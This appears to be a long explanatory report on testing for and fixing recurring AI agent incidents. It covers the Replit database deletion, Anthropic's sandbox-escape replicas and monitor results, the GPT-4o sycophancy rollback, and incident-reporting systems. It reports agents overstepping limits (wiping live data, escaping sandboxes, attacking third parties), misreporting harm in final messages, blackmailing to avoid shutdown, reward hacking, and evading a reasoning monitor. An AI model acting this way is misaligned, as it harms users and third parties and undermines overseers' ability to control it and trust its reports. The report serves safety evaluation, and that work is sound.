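In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, although the user had declared a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues built a version of the incident in which the agent has to fix a bug during a freeze. Running the software's own tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 live records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their runs, but the records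 survived all 15 control runs.

Before testing any models, the researchers ran two simple scripts through the test. The reckless script had to cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control, and the careful script had to cause no harm in either. After each run, a program inspected the database, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In 77 of the 136 runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

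Wang and colleagues built 108 such tests from 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. Running all the tests on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a developer could run them before each release.

In 51 of the tests, none of the five models caused harm. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of those incidents with no change to the test, including one in which an agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, so current models probably no longer make these mistakes. Another 16 recurred in at least one model after the researchers corrected the test, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the report. No model repeated the other 12, which include EchoLeak. Most of those 12 reports contained little about what led the agent to the harmful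 step, so the test designers had to guess.

Two designers can also build different tests from the same report. When another AI model rebuilt the tests for 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions gave the same result about whether the incident recurred for only 6 of the 11. Each version had only about three runs, so chance explains some of the disagreement, but relying on a single version would still be unwise.

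The choice of incidents also affects what the tests measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records whether each event harmed a real party, as the Replit deletion did, or only demonstrated that harm was possible, as EchoLeak did. A developer that drew its tests only from demonstrations would mostly test resistance to malicious instructions, which rarely caused real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' collection.

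### Anthropic's replicas

After its models' break-ins, Anthropic built three scenarios based on its own incidents and those of other organisations. In the first, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The second gives it ordinary software work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. In all three, an AI model called an auditor simulates the whole environment as the run proceeds and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

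For the hacking exercise, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

| Model | Hacking exercise: severe harm | Software work: tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked "Hugging Face" |
|---|---|---|---|
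| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

With 150 runs of the hacking exercise, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 31% and 33% is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst on all the replicas, but its own figures show Sonnet 4.6 doing worse on the sandbox test. A single score for whether the incident would happen again would hide the fact that Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during software work but did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs.

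A column of zeros could mean that the models are safe or that the test is too hard to fail. Anthropic could rule out the second explanation by testing a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed practice environments that rewarded cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure suggests about 50 runs. If the other models had as many, their true attack rates could still be as high as 6%.

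#### Why Anthropic is cautious

In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying that the environment was a simulation. They were right that it was, as in Anthropic's longer re-runs of the incidents, so the harm is hard to interpret.

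Anthropic offers two explanations. The auditor may have given the models good reason for their conclusion, for instance by sending "human" messages that read as if a language model had written them. Or the models may have been looking for a reason to continue with an impossible task, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the real incident. Anthropic did not analyze these runs in the same detail as the incident, so it can't say how much each explanation contributed.

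The newer models did less harm partly because they concluded less often that they were in a simulation. But when they did conclude this, they were also less likely than the older models to do severe harm. This second difference is better evidence of progress, because it can't be explained by the newer models finding the replica more convincing.

The percentages are also poor estimates of what would happen in real use, because the auditor pushes for misbehaviour and a fixed environment would not. In the AI Security Institute's test with real internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in 21% of runs. The figure for severe harm in the replica was 82%, although the two tests used different tasks and definitions of harm.

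Nor does Anthropic know how often models meet such conditions outside a test. The rate in use depends on both factors:

harm per task = how often the conditions arise × harm rate under those conditions

Suppose a model does harm in 33% of cases when it faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. If one task in a million is like this, a model that handles 10 million tasks a day will do harm about three times a day, and if one in a thousand is, about 3,300 times. Tests in the replica measure only the 33% rate. Estimating how often such tasks come up requires looking at real use.

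In their simulations of the AI Security Institute's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from providers other than Anthropic, though Mythos 5 stood out.

### Would existing safeguards have caught it?

An incident can also serve as a test of the safeguards around a model. Anthropic ran several of its own safeguards over the records of its first three incidents to see which would have caught them:

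| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that can stop a run | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks in released products | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode, which checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code | Caught | Mostly missed | Caught |
| Monitor that reviews runs afterwards, including the model's reasoning | Missed | Caught | Caught |

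The last monitor is the one that Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled. Anthropic is working to make it more robust and in the meantime has added another monitor that looks specifically for incidents like these.

The results in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic built the new monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so they should catch these three. The classifiers flag offensive hacking in general, including the permitted part of the exercise, so Anthropic switches them off for cybersecurity tests. Leaving them on would have prevented the incidents, but only by preventing the tests as well. To judge a safeguard, a developer also has to run it on harmless records and count the false alarms.

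A recording also shows only where a safeguard would first have stepped in, not what the model would have done next. Anthropic re-ran its models from the point where auto mode blocked them, but only a limited number of times.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a new model takes a recurrence test 3,000 times and never fails. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

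(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs it is 0.1%. For a model that handles 10 million tasks a day, that leaves room for a great many failures:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
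| 300 | 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | up to 1 |

The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Most recurrence tests are far smaller than any of these. Wang and colleagues ran each of the five models three times on most of their tests, which gives 15 runs per test. Even if all 15 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%.

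*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a rare failure never appears in *m* tests but does appear in *N* real uses. With ε as the failure rate, it is approximately:

e<sup>−*m*ε</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*N*ε</sup>)

If a model fails once in every 100,000 tasks, 3,000 tests will miss the failure 97% of the time. At 10 million tasks a day, the same model would fail about 100 times daily. The developer would therefore very probably see no failures in testing, release the model, and receive the first reports within hours.

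#### Repeating a scenario is not enough

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each run is an independent sample of the situations the model will face. Test designers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the failure depends on the situation, the 3,000 runs sample only 30 situations. The upper bound on the share of situations that trigger the failure is then 3/30, or 10%.

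In Wang and colleagues' tests, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between the five models. A developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from testing a hundred new scenarios than from running an old one a hundred more times.

Researchers can also try to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The risk from the worst queries follows a power law as the number of queries grows, so the trend in the test can predict that risk in deployment. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

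That helps in deciding whether to worry, but the method works only if the rare failures lie on the same curve as the common ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* describes how this assumption breaks when a rare failure has a separate cause that never came up in the test. Mythos 5's break-in looks like such a case, since it took an impossible task and an accidental internet connection to trigger it.

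### Do the tests resemble real use?

A developer can make a test more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's final answer and having the new model write its own. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to predict how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although a few were much further off.

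The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from genuine conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations and nearly 100% of the items in some traditional tests.

But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times. Past conversations may also differ from future ones, because people find new uses for a better model. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to targeted tests. Replayed traffic shows how often ordinary situations go wrong, and a recurrence test can create a rare situation on purpose.

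Representative traffic is especially hard to find for a general-purpose model. ChatGPT conversations contain little information about how the same model would behave inside a bank's software, with the bank's instructions and access to its accounts. OpenAI extended the method to agents using 120,000 runs by its own employees, but their work is not very typical.

Even a perfectly representative sample can contain too few examples of a dangerous use to show how often it fails. Suppose 1% of a model's tasks let it delete files. A random sample of 3,000 tasks would contain about 30 of these. If none of the 3,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for all tasks but 10% for tasks with deletion. At 10 million tasks a day, 100,000 would involve deletion, and up to 10,000 of those could fail. A company whose product deletes files should run its own test of deletion rather than rely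 on the 0.1% bound.

Newer models may also be better at noticing tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis, which found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

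A model's awareness that it is being tested could make it behave worse or better. In Anthropic's replicas, the newer models did severe harm only after deciding that nothing was real, so awareness may have raised their rates of severe harm. A model that suspects someone is grading its conduct might instead behave better than usual. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation.

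### Passing the test without curing the fault

Anthropic tested its models before release, but it had never given them a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and that couldn't be solved within its scope. It has now made its three replicas a standard part of pre-release testing. It is also preparing tests that run for thousands of turns or involve several agents, and it expects other gaps remain.

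Adding the last incident to the test set does not remove the underlying fault. Mythos 5.1 scored 0% on the sandbox replica, which tested only one way of crossing a boundary in one kind of work. Yet Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, an event Anthropic rated as low severity.

Tests of different steps in the same incident can also give very different results. Anthropic's Hugging Face replica tests whether a model carries out the attack, and no released model did. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier step, in which agents with impossible tasks began to coordinate on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and left half without a key they needed. Of those 35 agents, 11 posted requests for help on the board. When the configuration listed a read-only mirror instead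 of the board, no agent posted. A developer that ran only the Hugging Face replica would have no warning of the behaviour that started the real incident.

Developers can instead test for the general fault. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, for example, uses 12 scenarios. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 out of 10 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on bias, even though it did severe harm far less often in the hacking replica. Because the two kinds of test can rank models differently, a developer needs both.

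The developer should also test for the general fault in settings unlike the original. For Mythos 5's break-in, one test might give an accounting agent two ledgers that cannot be reconciled and a login belonging to another firm. A second might give a purchasing agent an order that no approved supplier can fill. The developer should keep some of these tests out of training, because a model trained on similar cases can pass a test without behaving better elsewhere.

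Old tests remain useful after a model passes them because a later version may fail them again. When Wang and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 of their tests, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It caused no harm in five tests that at least four of the earlier models had failed. On another 30 tests, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to the incident version. A developer should report these 30 tests separately, because an empty reply doesn't show what the model would do in a product where the filter lets the request through.

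## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

A test can show how often a fault recurs, but someone still has to decide what to change. Most incidents have several possible fixes. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the deployer can take away its permission to delete, the developer can retrain the model, or both can act. The options differ in how quickly they work, how many products they affect and what else they disrupt.

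### Fixes at different layers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early attempt to list what developers can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It describes five kinds of correction. Developers can restrict certain users, limit how much people use the model, remove features or capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They can also combine these, for example by cutting off everyone except emergency services and other customers who would be in danger without the model.

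Containment limits the spread of harm, while remediation fixes the underlying problem. A developer can disable a malicious user's account in minutes, but other users can exploit the same weakness until the developer changes the model or its filters. Containment can also reduce the pressure to fix the underlying problem, because the complaints stop.

The table below covers a wider range of fixes. The speeds are only a rough guide.

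| Fix | Speed | Reach | Common side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Minutes to hours | Chosen users or products | Some harmless users lose access |
| System prompt | Hours | Usually one product | The model may ignore the new instruction or apply it where it doesn't belong |
| Tool permissions | Hours to days | One product | The agent can do less, or people have to approve more requests |
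| Filters | Hours to weeks | Every product that uses them | False alarms, and misses when someone rewords a request |
| Isolation | Days to weeks | Whatever runs inside the isolated environment | The agent loses access to outside systems it may need |
| Rollback or withdrawal | About a day, if an older version is ready | Every product that uses the version | A rollback loses the update's improvements, and a withdrawal can break products |
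| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Staff procedures | Weeks or longer | Later decisions across the organisation | Work slows down, and people may skip steps |

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw a widely used model. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also suggest exceptions in service contracts, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of constant availability.

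Someone also needs the authority to act quickly. In one of their scenarios, a model starts hacking other users' requests, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats these corrections as one part of a layered defence. Companies have since used several of the corrections. OpenAI rolled back a model in 2025, and Anthropic paused some of its testing and training in 2026. The 2023 list mostly covers ways to restrict a model that customers already use, but Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so much of its response involved the test environments and the model's training.

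### Why a model is hard to patch

Fixing an ordinary software bug leaves most of the program unchanged, but retraining a model to stop one behavior adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The developer therefore has to check for changes in everything the model does.

Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some targeted edits to a model noticeably lowered its scores on several benchmarks. They also note that rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse harmless ones. A fix may also leave the original problem in place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove its ability to produce them.

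Because many products share the model, even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a fault causes 500 harmful answers a day in one product, and retraining would prevent 450 of them. The retrained model would also wrongly refuse an extra 0.1% of requests. If all the products together handle 10 million requests a day, that is 10,000 wrong refusals. A filter in the affected product might prevent just as many harmful answers. Even if it wrongly blocked 1% of that product's 100,000 daily requests, it would cause only 1,000 wrong refusals. (All these numbers are invented.)

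The filter looks better if only one product has the fault. But if 50 similar products have it, their filters would together block 50,000 harmless requests a day, and retraining would be less disruptive.

Developers can undo a fault more easily before release. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, without any customer having to switch versions.

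The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep running the old one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. Deployers can still add filters or reduce an agent's permissions in their own products, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to add these safeguards.

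### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

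Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. As well as complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Several checks could have stopped the release:

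- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- A small group of users tried the model, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy was not among the problems they explicitly flagged.

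OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in the trial.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

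The prompt change was a containment measure, and the rollback removed the faulty model. OpenAI could do both without knowing exactly which changes were responsible. But the rollback also removed any real improvements in the update, and OpenAI would need to know which combination of changes had caused the problem to restore those improvements safely.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added sycophancy tests and said that behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

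Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. But neither account gives measurements of sycophancy before the update, after the prompt change and after the rollback, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt change helped. The new rule on blocking launches also depends on someone trusting a vague concern over good numbers, which OpenAI failed to do in April.

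### Anthropic's changes in 2026

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic described how it was responding to its models' break-ins. Some of the measures in its post had started months before it discovered the incidents, so the table lists those separately.

| Layer | After the discovery | Earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk internal cybersecurity tests, with models trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses | Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default |
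| Filters and monitoring | A classifier blocks escape attempts before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person | Reviews of a sample of test transcripts afterwards, with live monitoring of some high-risk tests |
| Prompt | Testing partners must state the permitted targets, actions and network limits | None described |
| Access | A pause in cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data |
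| Training | A pause of several weeks in higher-risk environments, some of which remained closed | A freeze of about a month on changes to all training environments, to repair them |
| Staff procedures | Testing partners must verify isolation before every test and confirm that each task can be solved | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |

Whether a measure was a response to an incident depends partly on when it began. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move of 150 engineers as a new change. According to Anthropic, the move was part of an effort that began in April, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents took place.

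#### What each change can prevent

Isolation is probably the most dependable of these fixes, because it works whether or not the model correctly identifies its surroundings. But it is of limited use for a product that needs internet access.

The new rule about prompts addresses a more specific cause. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the claim that the model has no access is false, and the model may take it as evidence that any website it reaches is simulated. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply, but it may not be enough by itself, since Mythos 5 became much less likely to obey a reminder after only a few turns.

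Checking that a task can be solved removes another contributing factor. Anthropic notes that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The check takes little effort and doesn't depend on improving the model's behavior.

Anthropic had to adjust the classifier before it could be used in training, because the original version might have taught models to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. Anthropic does not explain what it changed.

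Repairing the training environments is the only fix in the table that could improve the model's own behaviour in every product. During the freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored them only after repairs. But some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, because a better detector would not have solved that problem.

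Early evidence about the sandboxes is encouraging, though configuration mistakes remained common enough for models to find them. Anthropic searched transcripts from recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

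Outside testing firms can carry a weakness, or a fix, from one developer to another. ITPro reports that one firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's rules apply to partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These rules will protect other developers' models only if the partners adopt them for all their work.

### What organisations say they do after incidents

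OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts. For a broader picture, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and AIAAIC, with one news article for each. A language model found reported responses in 6,902 of them, and the researchers classified 6,893.

The researchers started from an MIT list of measures for reducing AI risk, which had four categories: governance, technical security, operational processes and transparency. The list was based on published frameworks and didn't cover some responses to real incidents well, so they added four more categories: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The expanded list has 32 labels, and one incident can have up to five of them.

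| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45%, depending on the database |
| Investigating the incident | 33% |
| Reporting the incident | 31% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25%, depending on the database |
| Training, hiring or support for people affected | 14% |
| Financial or market measures | 13–16%, depending on the database |
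| Denial or avoidance | 4% |
| Protections against conflicts of interest | Less than 0.1% (six entries) |

According to these articles, organisations investigate incidents more often than they restrict the system involved. But journalists can easily report a lawsuit or an announced investigation, while a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. Denial is probably undercounted too, because a company that says nothing rarely makes the news.

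The data also includes promises as responses, whether or not the organisation kept them. After finding errors in many of its AI-written articles, the technology news site CNET told its staff it would stop using AI to write them. A month later, it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

Some responses punish a user but leave the system unchanged. Popchanovska and colleagues looked closely at five entries about lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases invented by AI. Courts imposed penalties, including a $5,000 fine in New York and $31,000 in costs in California, but none of the five entries reported any restriction on the AI tool. The penalties may make lawyers check their citations, but they don't make the tool less likely to invent cases.

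Popchanovska and colleagues did not study which responses work. To find out, someone would have to follow each incident for months or years and record whether it happened again. They list this as future work.

### Do fixes carry over to new situations?

A fix can resolve the incident that prompted it without preventing similar faults elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

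The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that a gap in safety training was mostly responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools and a goal. Without safety training for that situation, the model probably fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included stories about badly behaved AIs.

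The researchers first tried the obvious fix and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, with answers in which the AI behaved well. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well. In a third set of training examples, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests |
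|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results, so a developer that looked only at the original tests would have had no reason to prefer the model trained on advice. But that model did best in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much training text. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits.

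The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training instead.

Training on a test also makes the test less useful. A high blackmail rate was a sign that something was wrong with the model, but after the training the rate is low whether or not the wider problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. It is a poor choice when the incident is a symptom of a broader problem.

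Choosing training examples that look different from the test is not enough either. The advice in the third set had gone through several steps, and in the last one Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. When the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, barely less often than with no added training. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered at least as much as their subject.

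#### Do the improvements last?

Later training could undo a fix. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model on documents about Anthropic's principles, then put them through reinforcement learning. The improvements lasted, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo them. Long training on programming or other tasks where the model is rewarded for results would be a harder test.

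In a separate project, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers let Claude see some tests while it worked and hid others. The best methods also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large, without reducing the abilities the researchers measured. Depending on the problem, these methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

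This is good evidence that some fixes carry over, at least to other tests of the same problem. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks. They also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's work. For example, Claude had learned that it could obtain the answers to a test or report only its best results. People under pressure to show that their fix works may be tempted to do the same.

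### How to check a fix

The team should choose its measures before it makes the change, because once the results are in, it can too easily pick whichever number looks best. Suppose an agent has been deleting the wrong files, and the developer retrains the model to ask for confirmation before every deletion. The obvious measure is the number of wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks. The team should also choose a measure of side effects, such as the share of tasks that the agent fails to finish, and decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the fix.

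It also needs a comparison. People usually act after an unusually bad period, and the number of incidents may then fall by itself. Suppose that some customers get the new model and others keep the old one for a month. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Wrong deletions fall from 12 to 4 per 100,000 tasks with the new model, and from 12 to 9 with the old one:

(4 − 12) − (9 − 12) = −5

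The fix therefore prevented about five wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks, not eight. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more likely if the developer assigns customers to them at random. If the fault is dangerous, the developer shouldn't leave anyone with the old model just to get a better comparison. It can run both versions on copies of recorded tasks instead.

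For a general-purpose model, the developer has to repeat the check in other products:

| Product | Wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks, before and after | Unfinished tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| File organiser | 12 → 4 | 1% → 1% |
| Coding tool | 9 → 8 | 2% → 2% |
| Overnight backup service | 3 → 3 | 1% → 15% |

The fix works well in the file organiser, where someone reported the original incident. It does little in the coding tool, perhaps because programmers approve requests without reading them. It is harmful in the backup service, where many backups never finish because nobody is awake to answer the agent's questions. An average across the three products could hide these differences. The developer could make confirmation optional for each product, and would need to tell deployers what the setting does.

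The team should also set a date to review the fix, based on how often the incident used to happen. If a product averaged three incidents a month and the fix did nothing, the chance of a month without any would be e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, so one quiet month is fairly good evidence that the fix works. If it averaged one incident every two months, the chance of a quiet month would be 61%, and the team would have to wait six months for equally good evidence. These figures assume that use stays the same and the incidents are independent. For rare incidents, the team may have to rely mainly on recurrence tests.

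A fix that works at first can also stop working. Users may turn off the confirmation requests, or an update may bring back an old instruction, as happened with Grok in July 2025. The team should repeat its tests after each change to the model, prompt or scaffolding, as well as on the review date. It should also review temporary restrictions. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits how many requests customers can make, spends several months adding better safeguards, and then lifts the limit. If no date is set for that decision, a company might lift a restriction as soon as customers complain, or leave it in place long after staff have forgotten why it was needed.

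## Who investigates and how the findings reach others

A fix protects only the organisations that hear about it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

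To prevent that kind of accident, someone outside the airline has to hear about near misses, and pilots have to be willing to admit to them.

### Learning and accountability

An incident report can be used to learn how to prevent a repeat or to hold those responsible accountable for the harm. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to do both, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer information to a regulator that may fine it for what it reveals. They suggest that AI could have separate systems, such as one in which companies voluntarily share information and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

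In the United States, three agencies split the work of aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules. NASA, which has no power over pilots, runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected over 2 million reports since 1976. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules or issue fines.

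A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can describe the mistake to NASA, whose staff remove identifying details before they add the report to a public database. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it will usually waive the penalty, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA ran the first version of the scheme itself, but soon handed it to NASA because it expected pilots to trust a neutral body more.

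The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. It then publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations. The FAA must reply to any addressed to it but can reject them. US law keeps the board's report, including its opinion about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the facts that its investigators collected.

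American railways copied the confidential reporting scheme, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Railways that join must agree not to discipline workers for certain mistakes they report. The large freight companies objected that workers could use the scheme to escape punishment for mistakes their managers already knew about. The rail scheme needed each employer's consent, whereas the FAA could protect pilots from its own penalties without asking the airlines.

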